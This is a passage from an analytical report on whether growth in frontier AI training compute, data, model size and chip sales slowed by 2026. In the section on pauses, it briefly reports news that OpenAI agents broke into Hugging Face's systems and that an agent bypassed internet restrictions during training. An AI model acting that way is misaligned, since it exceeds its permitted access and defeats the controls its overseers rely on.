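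This gap can be hard to see on a chart. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots the running maximum from Epoch AI's database, with a latest observation in August 2026. A running maximum stays at the old record until someone publishes a higher estimate. If Grok 4 still held the record in August 2026, the line had been flat for 13 months. It would look the same whether developers had stopped training larger models or had only stopped disclosing enough to estimate their compute.

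### Whether the 5x figure could show a slowdown

Epoch AI's dashboard gives a single growth rate for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. The estimate began as a May 2024 fit to the ten largest language models, with a 90% interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. The current version uses the top five and has a narrower interval of 4x to 6x. A longer period makes the average more precise but less sensitive to recent changes.

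Suppose that an analyst fits a straight line to evenly spaced models and the slope changes when a fraction u of the period is left. The fitted slope is then

old slope + (3u² − 2u³) × change in slope

The last two years make up 29% of a seven-year period, but a change in slope at their start has a weight of only 20%. A change at the start of the last year has a weight of less than 6%, because the new slope has had little time to move the later models away from the old line. The table shows the growth rate the analyst would report.

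| Actual growth over seven years | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|
| 5x throughout | 5.0x |
| 5x, then 3x in the last year | 4.9x |
| 5x, then none in the last year | 4.6x |
| 5x, then 3x in the last two years | 4.5x |
| 5x, then none in the last two years | 3.6x |

The first four results all round to 5x, so growth could have stopped for a year without changing the headline figure. If growth fell to 3x after five years at 5x, the fitted rate would take about four more years to drop below 4x, the lower end of Epoch AI's current interval.

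Even this assumes that the analyst has estimates up to the end. The dashboard's trend rises by a factor of about 10,000, but growth of 5x a year from January 2020 to November 2026 would give about 60,000. The fitted trend most likely stops around late 2025, when the estimates run out, although rounding and a later starting date could explain some of the difference. If the fit contains few models from 2026, it can't show a slowdown that began after Grok 4, however long we wait. The unchanged figure of 5x is good evidence about average growth since 2020 but very weak evidence about growth in the past year.

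An analyst looking for a recent slowdown should fit the period since 2023 separately and report the uncertainty interval, which would be wide. A line through the four successive record holders in the first table (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4) gives growth of 4.4x a year. That is slightly below 5x, but it rests on four estimates, two of them for models from the same company.

### Pauses and shelved models

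Even good estimates for 2026 would need careful interpretation, because some models were delayed or never released for reasons other than a lack of chips. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

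In September, an agent got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal safety tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

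A short pause hardly matters in itself, because at 5x a year, two weeks of growth is only 6%, far less than the error in any estimate. A long delay matters more because analysts usually date a model by its release. Suppose a developer planned to release a model in December 2026 with ten times Grok 4's compute, in line with the 5x trend, but held it back for six months. Measured growth since Grok 4 would be 3.3x a year, which would look like a slowdown even though the developer had the chips and used them on schedule.

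Ordinary delays also lengthen the wait for the next training compute record. xAI planned to launch Grok 5 at the end of 2025 but missed that date, according to R&D World. If Grok 5 was going to set the next record, the delay postponed it whether or not xAI had enough chips.

Epoch AI's database includes only publicly known models, so it may miss a model that is trained but not released. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought that the largest models would generally be public. That was a reasonable assumption when companies released their best models quickly, but it is weaker if safety tests can keep the most capable ones from being released. Analysts could ask developers to report the compute and completion date of large training runs, even for unreleased models. They could then compare completion dates with release dates to tell whether training itself had slowed or only deployment had been delayed.

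## Training data and model size

Hardly any compute estimates exist for the newest frontier models, but developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish each model's parameter count and number of training tokens. The 6ND formula estimates training compute from these two numbers, so they show how much of its growth has come from larger models and how much from more data.

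### How compute growth divides between data and size

Taking logarithms of C ≈ 6ND turns the product into a sum, so growth rates in OOM per year add up:

growth in compute = growth in parameters + growth in tokens processed

If compute grows 5x a year, or 0.70 OOM, slower growth in data has to go with faster growth in parameters:

| Growth in tokens per year | OOM | Growth in parameters per year | OOM |
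|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x | 0.57 | 1.35x | 0.13 |
| 2.2x | 0.35 | 2.2x | 0.35 |
| 1.5x | 0.18 | 3.3x | 0.52 |
| None | 0 | 5x | 0.70 |

The second row shows the compute-optimal path. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that a given amount of compute produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. To keep that ratio, a developer must increase parameters and training tokens at the same rate.

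Training data has grown much faster than model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its training compute of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP implies about 300 billion tokens. Four years later, Meta used about 120 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, which had 2.3 times as many parameters and 53 times as many training tokens. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 83% of the increase in compute.

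Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight language models has grown 3.1x a year since 2022. If these models' training compute grew 5x a year, their data would have grown 3.9x a year (√(5 × 3.1)) and their active parameters 1.3x (√(5 / 3.1)). The 5x rate comes from a different set of models, but the 3.9x figure is close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 3.7x a year for data.

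### Estimates of dataset growth

The 3.7x figure is the latest estimate for language datasets, but others are lower. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of about 80 dataset sizes. Our World in Data calculated rates for all notable models and for language models alone.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year |
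|---|---|---|
| All notable models (Our World in Data) | 2010 to October 2024 | 2.3x to 2.5x |
| Language models (Our World in Data) | 2010 to October 2024 | 3x |
| About 80 large language models (Villalobos and colleagues) | 2010 to 2024 | 2.4x (95% interval 1.9x to 3.0x) |
| Language models (Epoch AI) | Models up to August 2025 | 3.7x |

Epoch AI's rate is outside the interval of Villalobos and colleagues, and after five years, growth of 3.7x a year produces a dataset about nine times as large as growth of 2.4x. Epoch AI's summary gives no interval. All four estimates are single averages, and none comes with a test for a change in the growth rate, as some compute estimates do. Training data growth also seems to get less attention than it did. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) had a section on training data, but its November 2026 dashboard gives no rate for it.

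Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes mixes units. It lists 2.0 trillion data points for Llama 2 70B but 1.5 trillion for Llama 2 7B, although Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens. The smaller number is evidently a count of words. The table also lists Falcon-180B, a 2023 model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, in words, but Llama 3.1 405B in tokens. The number of training tokens grew 4.5-fold between those two models, but the table shows a sixfold increase because the units differ.

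The next table gives every count in tokens. Most counts come from Epoch AI's data on tokens per parameter, and the rest from the developers' figures.

| Release | Model | Developer | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | mT5-XXL | Google | 1.0 |
| July 2022 | BLOOM-176B | BigScience | 0.38 |
| February 2023 | LLaMA 65B | Meta | 1.4 |
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 3.5 |
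| March 2024 | DBRX | Databricks | 12 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 15.6 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 18 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 14.8 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 40 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 36 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 15.5 |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | 23 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 30.5 |
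| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | 28.5 |

This is a selection, but a complete list of leading open models would not be much longer, and it would still leave out the largest models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Published counts can also conflict. Epoch AI's table lists 30 trillion tokens for each of the three Llama 4 models, while Meta reports about 40 trillion for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick.

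### What a token count includes

The number of tokens a model processes in training can be very different from the number of distinct tokens in its dataset. Salesforce trained CodeT5+ for 10.8 passes over a dataset of 51.5 billion tokens, so the model processed about 556 billion. Kunlun, a Chinese company, trained Skywork-13B on only about half of its 6-trillion-token dataset. Most large models are still trained for roughly one pass, so the two counts are usually close. But if developers kept their datasets the same size and went from one pass to four over two years, tokens processed would double every year while unique data didn't grow.

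Synthetic text makes a larger difference to recent models. Meta says it used no text from other language models in the pretraining data for Llama 3.1. The US company Arcee released Trinity Large in November 2025 after training it on 17 trillion tokens, over 8 trillion of them synthetic. That total is 9% higher than for Llama 3.1 405B, but it includes over 40% less human-written text. In 2024, synthetic text and AI rewrites of web pages made up an even larger share, 55%, of the training mixture for Microsoft's phi-4.

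When developers publish counts of training tokens, they rarely include the text that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains on 30 trillion tokens of ordinary text in each of two years, and its model generates 1 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning in the first year and 20 trillion in the second. The published count would stay at 30 trillion, but the total including generated text would rise from 31 trillion to 50 trillion, or 1.6x.

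The right count depends on the question. Tokens processed matter for compute, whereas unique human-written text matters for whether the supply is running out.

### Has data growth slowed?

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 13 counts since 2022 gives growth of 3.2x a year. A line with a kink in mid-2024 fits far better, with growth of 6.8x a year before the kink and 1.4x after it. The F statistic is 29, well above any reasonable cut-off for a breakpoint chosen after looking at the data.

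But this result depends on starting in 2022. Adding mT5-XXL, the 2020 model at the top of the table, reduces F for the same breakpoint from 29 to 0.1. The fitted growth rates are then 2.6x a year before mid-2024 and 2.2x after. A line with one breakpoint can't fit the whole series well, because token counts barely rose between 2020 and 2022, rose quickly until 2024, and then rose slowly.

Growth was probably steepest in the middle of the period because developers began using more training data per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than 2 training tokens per parameter and BLOOM had 2.2, about a tenth of the ratio that the Chinchilla work recommended in 2022. Developers then moved to the new ratio and soon went well beyond it. That shift could raise growth only for a while, so the later slowdown is partly a return from an unusually fast period.

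Recent growth is slow even compared with the longer trend. The fitted rate for the ten models since March 2024 is 1.6x a year (90% interval 1.1x to 2.2x), below all four estimates in the earlier table. Growth also slowed at Zhipu AI, whose models' token counts grew 3.9x a year from GLM-130B in 2022 to GLM-4.5 in 2025, but only 1.5x a year from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.

The interval is probably too narrow, because the models are not independent. For example, Kimi K2.5 includes all of Kimi K2's training. The result also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, four times as many as for any other model. This number may come from an estimate of compute, and it is suspicious because the smaller gpt-oss-20b has 23 trillion. Including gpt-oss-120b would raise growth since March 2024 to 1.8x.

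Growth in disclosed token counts has therefore probably slowed among leading open models since 2024, although releases after February 2026 could change that. There is no comparable evidence for the largest closed models. The open models also used much less training compute. By the 6ND formula, training GLM-5 took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the estimate for Grok 4, so GLM-5's developer may have been limited by compute rather than by a lack of text.

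### How much public text there is

Villalobos and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply of human-written text. They started from the size of the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines can find:

1. Google's index contains about 250 billion pages (95% interval 100 billion to 1,200 billion).
2. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, according to data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
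3. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the indexed web holds around 250 billion × 7,000 / 4 = 440 trillion tokens.
4. Developers can use between 10% and 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse.
5. Repeating the text can make it worth three to five times as many tokens.

With middle values of 20% and 4, the result is 440 × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 350 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a range, ran simulations, and estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens of raw text (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Much of that comes from repetition, and the amount of distinct usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

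The weakest input is the size of the web. The method gives almost no growth in Google's index over a decade, which is odd because people keep creating pages. As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total text people have uploaded over the years. They got 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, an upper bound for the indexed web because it includes pages that search engines can't reach. They settled on growth of 0% to 10% a year for the indexed stock, which is much slower than the growth in datasets.

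They then projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One continued the historical growth of 2.4x a year from the largest datasets of the time, about 10 trillion tokens. The other started from a forecast of training compute, C, and assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which gives:

tokens = √(20C / 6)

The combined projections give a median date of 2028 for using the full stock, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. At that point, a compute-optimal training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4.

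The date when the stock of training data runs out depends on how far developers exceed the optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining. At five times the optimal ratio, a model uses √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much data for the same compute, and the stock would run out in 2027. At 100 times, it would have run out in 2025. Llama 3 70B was trained at about ten times the optimal ratio.

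If we start instead from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in December 2026 if they grew 3.7x a year, in autumn 2027 at 2.4x, and around the start of 2030 at 1.6x. The growth rate matters more than the exact size of the stock of usable text. At 2.4x a year, a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer.

Estimates like these can still change a lot. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that high-quality language data would run out before 2026. They thought that about half of good data had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which put the stock near 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also showed that models could learn from repeated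 text, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

### Repetition, synthetic text and other sources

Repeating text works well at first. Villalobos and colleagues describe experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating data or adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. But the model learned less from each extra pass. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition could increase the effective size of a dataset by a factor of 3 to 15 at most. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5 because reaching 15 would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient. Models were typically trained for one to four passes.

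Repeating good text can also be as useful as adding worse text. Marion and colleagues got their best result by keeping only about 10% of the original Common Crawl data. Using the other 90% seemed no better than repeating the best 10%. The supply of useful text therefore depends on what else developers could train on.

AI systems can produce far more text than people can. In 2024 OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. To match that, developers would need over 5 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day.

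The extra text is more useful for some tasks than others. When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, the new models' output became more uniform and less realistic. Mixing synthetic with human-written text reduced the problem. Training on synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the answers. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data.

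Developers have since started using synthetic text outside those fields by having models rewrite existing documents. For Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, Nvidia generated about 2.1 trillion tokens by rephrasing web pages with an Alibaba model. Moonshot rephrased text on general knowledge and mathematics for Kimi K2 and reported better results than from repeating the originals. Rewriting lets developers get more out of the text they have, but it adds few new facts. It extends the stock of text in much the same way as repetition does, so the gains from the two may overlap.

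Adding images and video to the indexed web would make the raw stock of training data four times as large, enough for only another 1.7 years if datasets grew 2.4x a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stocks at 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. Some developers already train on both text and visual data. For example, about half of Kimi K2.5's training tokens came from a stage that combined the two.

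Private messages and closed social media platforms might hold around 2,000 trillion tokens. Using them would delay running out of training text by about a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy, and competing companies own the data.

Training runs could keep growing even if no more data of any kind were available. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that making models larger while keeping the dataset at 300 trillion tokens could bring the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. After that, performance would level off. In this case, data would stop growing years before compute had to.

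### Model size since GPT-3

Between GPT-1 in June 2018 and GPT-3 in May 2020, OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters to 175 billion, or about 39x a year. GPT-4 is thought to have 1.8 trillion, which would mean that growth slowed to 2.3x a year after GPT-3. After GPT-4, leading models became smaller. The next table gives sizes in billions of parameters. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are estimates from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024).

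| Release | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 175 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1,800 | Not disclosed |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | About 200 | Not disclosed |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 400 | Not disclosed |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 355 | 32 |
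| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 744 | 40 |

GPT-4 was the first model for which OpenAI didn't disclose the number of parameters, according to The Decoder. Erdil estimated the size of its successors from their speed and price. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a model of serving costs, Erdil concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, though he thought this could easily be off by a factor of two. Better software or lower profit margins could also explain part of the price cut, but probably not all of the increase in speed.

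The large models of 2025 and 2026 are mixtures of experts, so their total parameters determine how much memory they need, but only their active parameters affect compute. From DBRX in March 2024 to Kimi K2 in July 2025, total parameters rose from 132 billion to 1,000 billion, a factor of 7.6, while active parameters fell from 36 billion to 32 billion. This change in size slightly reduced compute, but an analyst who put total parameters into the growth identity would conclude that larger models had increased it.

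The choice between counting active and total parameters also affects how overtrained a model appears. Kimi K2 had 484 training tokens per active parameter, 24 times the Chinchilla ratio, but 15.5 per total parameter, slightly below that ratio. The Chinchilla rule comes from dense models, so neither comparison is exact.

### Why developers chose smaller models

The Chinchilla rule minimises the cost of training, but a company also has to pay to run the model for its users. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper to run.

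Llama 3 70B shows the trade-off. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simple formula. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would have trained a model with 229 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. That model would probably have performed somewhat better, but would have used 3.3 times as much compute for each token it produced. Over 10 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model saves 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of what it took to train. Villalobos and colleagues modelled developers' costs and revenues and found that overtraining by up to 100 times could be most profitable, depending on how much demand rises with quality.

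Erdil thinks the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 was one of the main reasons that models shrank. Another was the move to the Chinchilla ratio from an earlier rule that favoured larger models and less data. Distillation helped smaller models match larger ones. Reasoning models also made speed more valuable, because they may write ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees.

Small models have become much more capable as a result. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had 540 billion parameters. Scientific American reports that by 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters could do the same. A fall in model size is therefore poor evidence that AI progress has slowed.

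### Has growth in size slowed?

Total model size is clearly growing more slowly than in the years before GPT-3, when it grew 39x a year, and seems to be growing more slowly than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. No model in the table has passed GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, although the largest closed models since GPT-4 may have. Among open models, the largest total rose from 176 billion parameters in July 2022 (BLOOM) to 1 trillion in July 2025 (Kimi K2), or 1.8x a year. The active size of leading open models has fallen since Llama 3.1 405B.

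Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because the move to the Chinchilla ratio could happen only once and demand was unlikely to surge as fast again. In December 2024 he gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold in three years (less than 2.2x a year). Outsiders can't check either forecast without knowing the sizes of the leading closed models.

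Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 3 took 22 times as much compute as GPT-4. If nearly all of that was ordinary pretraining, the growth identity implies that active parameters or tokens processed grew by at least √22 ≈ 4.7 times in under two years, or about 2.2 times a year, so they can't both have stalled before 2025 in the largest runs.

But the identity doesn't show whether model size or training data grew. Grok 3's compute would correspond to 2 trillion active parameters and 39 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or to 440 billion active parameters and 175 trillion tokens at DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400. The larger token count is over half the estimated stock of usable public text.

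## Chips, data centres and spending as a check

A developer can keep its training runs secret, but it needs chips, and most of them come from companies that report their revenue every quarter. If growth in training compute slows because developers can't get or afford enough chips, chip sales should show it even if developers don't publish the size of their models. But the accounts don't show how buyers use the chips, and the same hardware can train models, run experiments and answer users' questions.

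### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database tracks how many AI chips the largest makers sell each quarter. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's reported revenue from computing products, splits it among chip models using comments to investors, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. For example, revenue of $10 billion from a chip that costs $25,000 would mean 400,000 chips sold.

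Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit operations. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s.

Nvidia's revenue growth has clearly slowed. Epoch AI lists compute revenue of $11.3 billion, $38.9 billion and $102.3 billion for the fiscal years ending in January 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is growth of 3.4x and then 2.6x. In the next nine months Nvidia took in $111 billion. To grow 2.6x again that year, it would have needed $158 billion in the last quarter, more than in the previous three combined.

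### Two editions of one series

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a single exponential to quarterly chip sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Its October edition gives rates of roughly 6x in 2023 and 2.5x since 2024. A reader who saw only the two headlines might think growth had fallen during 2026.

In fact, the slowdown is already visible in the January data. Adding up the makers in that edition gives these totals, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

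| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 (incomplete) | 71 | 74 | 91 |
| 2023 | 117 | 245 | 394 | 534 |
| 2024 | 925 | 1,119 | 1,361 | 1,903 |
| 2025 | 2,718 | 3,047 | 3,892 | 1,547 (incomplete) |

Sales grew 5.9x from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023. A line fitted to the seven quarters from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 gives growth of 2.7x a year (90% interval 2.5x to 3.0x). Most of the difference between the two editions therefore comes from the choice of curve.

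A single exponential fits these data badly because growth was slow, then fast, then slow again. With bends at the start of 2023 and the start of 2024, the fitted growth rates are 2.4x, 7.3x and 2.6x a year. The F statistic for the two bends is 20.8. If the quarterly errors are independent, steady growth would produce a value that high less than 2% of the time, even allowing for the search through every possible pair of dates.

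So the slowdown looks like a return to about the earlier growth rate after a surge. However, that earlier rate is estimated from only four quarters of data, almost all of it on Nvidia sales.

The incomplete last quarter also affects the January result. That quarter includes less than a month of Nvidia's sales and none of AMD's, so total sales appear to fall by 60%. A line fitted to all 16 quarters gives growth of 3.4x a year, and leaving out the incomplete first and last quarters raises this to 3.9x. The published figure is 3.3x, so the published fit probably included the incomplete quarters.

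Another problem is that the data start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google but only in 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI doesn't correct for this, because the latter three made up less than 10% of chip production as of early 2024. That is true of the cumulative total in the table, but their share was 25% in the first quarter of 2024 alone. Adding them makes total sales appear to grow 1.7x in that quarter, compared with 1.3x for Nvidia and Google alone.

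Counting only Nvidia and Google lowers the long-run growth rate from 3.9x to 3.6x a year. The slowdown remains, but the best-fitting date for the second bend moves from early 2024 to the third quarter of 2023, with growth of 2.8x a year afterwards. The evidence for a break at the start of 2024 is also weaker. If quarterly shocks are permanent, the fall in growth after the start of 2024 is about 3.3 standard errors with all makers, but only 2.0 with Nvidia and Google alone.

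Errors in the chip counts are too small to explain the slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, whereas Epoch AI's method gives 2.54 million. Because Blackwell is the newest generation in the table, this error lowers only the end of the series. Adjusting the Blackwell figures to match Huang's raises estimated growth since early 2024 from 2.7x to just under 3x a year, which is still about half the 2023 rate.

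### Sales and the installed stock

The 3.3x figure measures growth in quarterly chip sales, but people often quote it as growth in the total number of chips. Epoch AI itself, in its summary, calls it growth in "total available computing capacity". Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, pairs it with a total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, as if that total had grown 3.3x a year.

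If no chips are retired, the two quantities are related as follows:

growth of stock = 1 + (sales this year / stock at the start of the year)

When sales slow down, the total stock of AI compute keeps growing faster than sales for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute grew 2.7x. So two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 had been installed that year. If sales in 2026 only matched those of 2025, the stock would still grow 1.67x, and an analyst who looked only at the stock would miss that sales had stopped growing.

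The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate sales growth from growth in the stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total compute capacity of all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 was 2.6x the total a year earlier. The January table puts the stock in mid-2025 at 12.6 million H100-equivalents, so sales over the next year would have been about 1.6 × 12.6 = 20 million. Sales were 9.0 million in the year to mid-2025 and 3.0 million in the year before that. Annual sales growth would then have fallen from 3.0x to 2.2x.

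This calculation is rough because it combines two editions of the data, and Epoch AI has since added another maker, China's Cambricon. But it agrees with the signs of further slowing that Epoch AI reported in October, which were not statistically significant. Those signs must come mainly from late 2025 and 2026, since the seven quarters up to September 2025 show no change in the growth rate.

A fall of this size would be hard to confirm so soon. Quarterly chip sales since 2024 are typically within about 7% of their trend, far closer than models' training compute, so a change in growth can be detected much sooner in chip sales. But with ten quarters of data and a change halfway through, the earlier formula gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown only if growth falls from 2.7x a year to about 1.9x or less.

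The series is also smoother than actual sales because Epoch AI spreads fiscal-quarter totals, and some half-year or annual totals, evenly over calendar quarters. This hides short-term changes and makes errors in neighbouring quarters similar, so the true statistical power is lower.

### Product launches and missing makers

Chip sales rise unevenly when makers change products. In the January table, total sales grew 43% in the first quarter of 2025, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100, and 12% in the second. Annualised growth therefore fell from 4.2x to 1.6x, but sales then grew 28% in the third quarter.

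Google's TPUs are a more recent example. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had just begun production shipments of a new version, the TPU 8i.

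Doubling every quarter would mean growing 16x a year, which can't last, but the launch is large enough to affect the world total. If sales had grown 2.5x since the second quarter of 2025, they would have been about 7.6 million H100-equivalents a year later. Another million from Broadcom would add 13%, half the normal growth for a quarter. The October edition came out six days before Epoch AI published this estimate, and was also too early to include Nvidia's Rubin chips. The first quarters that count both products could easily look like a recovery.

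Sales can also move to chipmakers that the data series does not cover. Meta and Microsoft design some of their own chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership estimates because the numbers are small. According to CRN, Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first-generation chip. If such chips replaced many of Nvidia's and the database did not add them, sales would appear to slow.

A chip that has been sold may not be in use yet. Epoch AI counts chips that are delivered and ready for installation, even if no data centre has switched them on. A shortage of buildings or electricity would therefore reduce usable compute before it reduced chip sales.

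### Operations or inference

The choice of unit can matter more than any of these problems. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the stock of chips grew 2.6x in 8-bit operations, but Epoch AI found that its capacity for agentic inference (running a trained model on long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6x.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, says that total AI chip capacity grew 4.6x in a year, with a 90% interval of 4.2x to 5.1x. The figure comes from the inference index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, as well as on arithmetic speed.

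Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell system, has eight times the inference capacity per chip of the older H200, a much larger gain than in peak compute. Blackwell chips therefore made up about 73% of the world's inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak compute. These figures are theoretical, and in a test with the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

The index has its own slowdown ahead. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3x as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6x growth of the stock, and the next step, from GB300 to Rubin, should bring a gain of only about 2.2x per chip. (This 3.3x has nothing to do with the January figure, which was in 8-bit operations.)

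Operations are the better unit for training compute. Epoch AI notes that H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, which usually depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory. Text generation during reinforcement learning is a partial exception. If reinforcement learning keeps taking a larger share of training, counting peak operations could understate how much useful training the new chips can do.

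### The largest data centres

Satellite images and building permits provide evidence that doesn't depend on company accounts. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The trend is based on nine record-holding sites, from a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents to Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 in May 2026.

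Growth was 4.6x a year up to June 2025 and 2.7x after that. With so few records, the result depends heavily on where we divide them. The first two records are three weeks apart, and leaving out the first lowers the early rate to 3.9x.

Construction plans suggest a further slowdown. In Epoch AI's list, xAI's Colossus 2 is due to become the largest site in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and no site passes it until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. The largest site's capacity would therefore grow 2.2x a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion, and Hyperion would be about 30% below the old trend.

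But a list of plans is least complete for the most distant dates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes sites that go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company could have started a record-breaking site after the list came out and still have it running by late 2027. The database covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and companies can bring forward or delay an expansion. The long gap is therefore a reason to keep watching the record, but it isn't yet evidence of a slowdown.

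The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. Computing capacity has grown faster, at 3.3x a year, which implies that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has risen about 1.4x a year. The power series covers only about two years, so it also can't show much about whether its growth rate has changed.

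### Investment and compute spending

The large cloud companies' capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI, or grew about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. We can't tell from two end points whether growth slowed in between, but spending clearly hasn't levelled off. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly $700 billion.

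Growth in chip spending has slowed more visibly. At the prices in Epoch AI's January table, buyers spent $2.8 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and $12.6 billion a year later, 4.5 times as much. From the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, spending rose from $20 billion to $51 billion, or 1.9x a year. Compute per dollar grew 1.3x in 2023 and 1.4x a year in the later period, so slower growth in spending explains the whole slowdown in chip sales. But the table uses one price for each chip model throughout, so it misses price changes from discounts and shortages.

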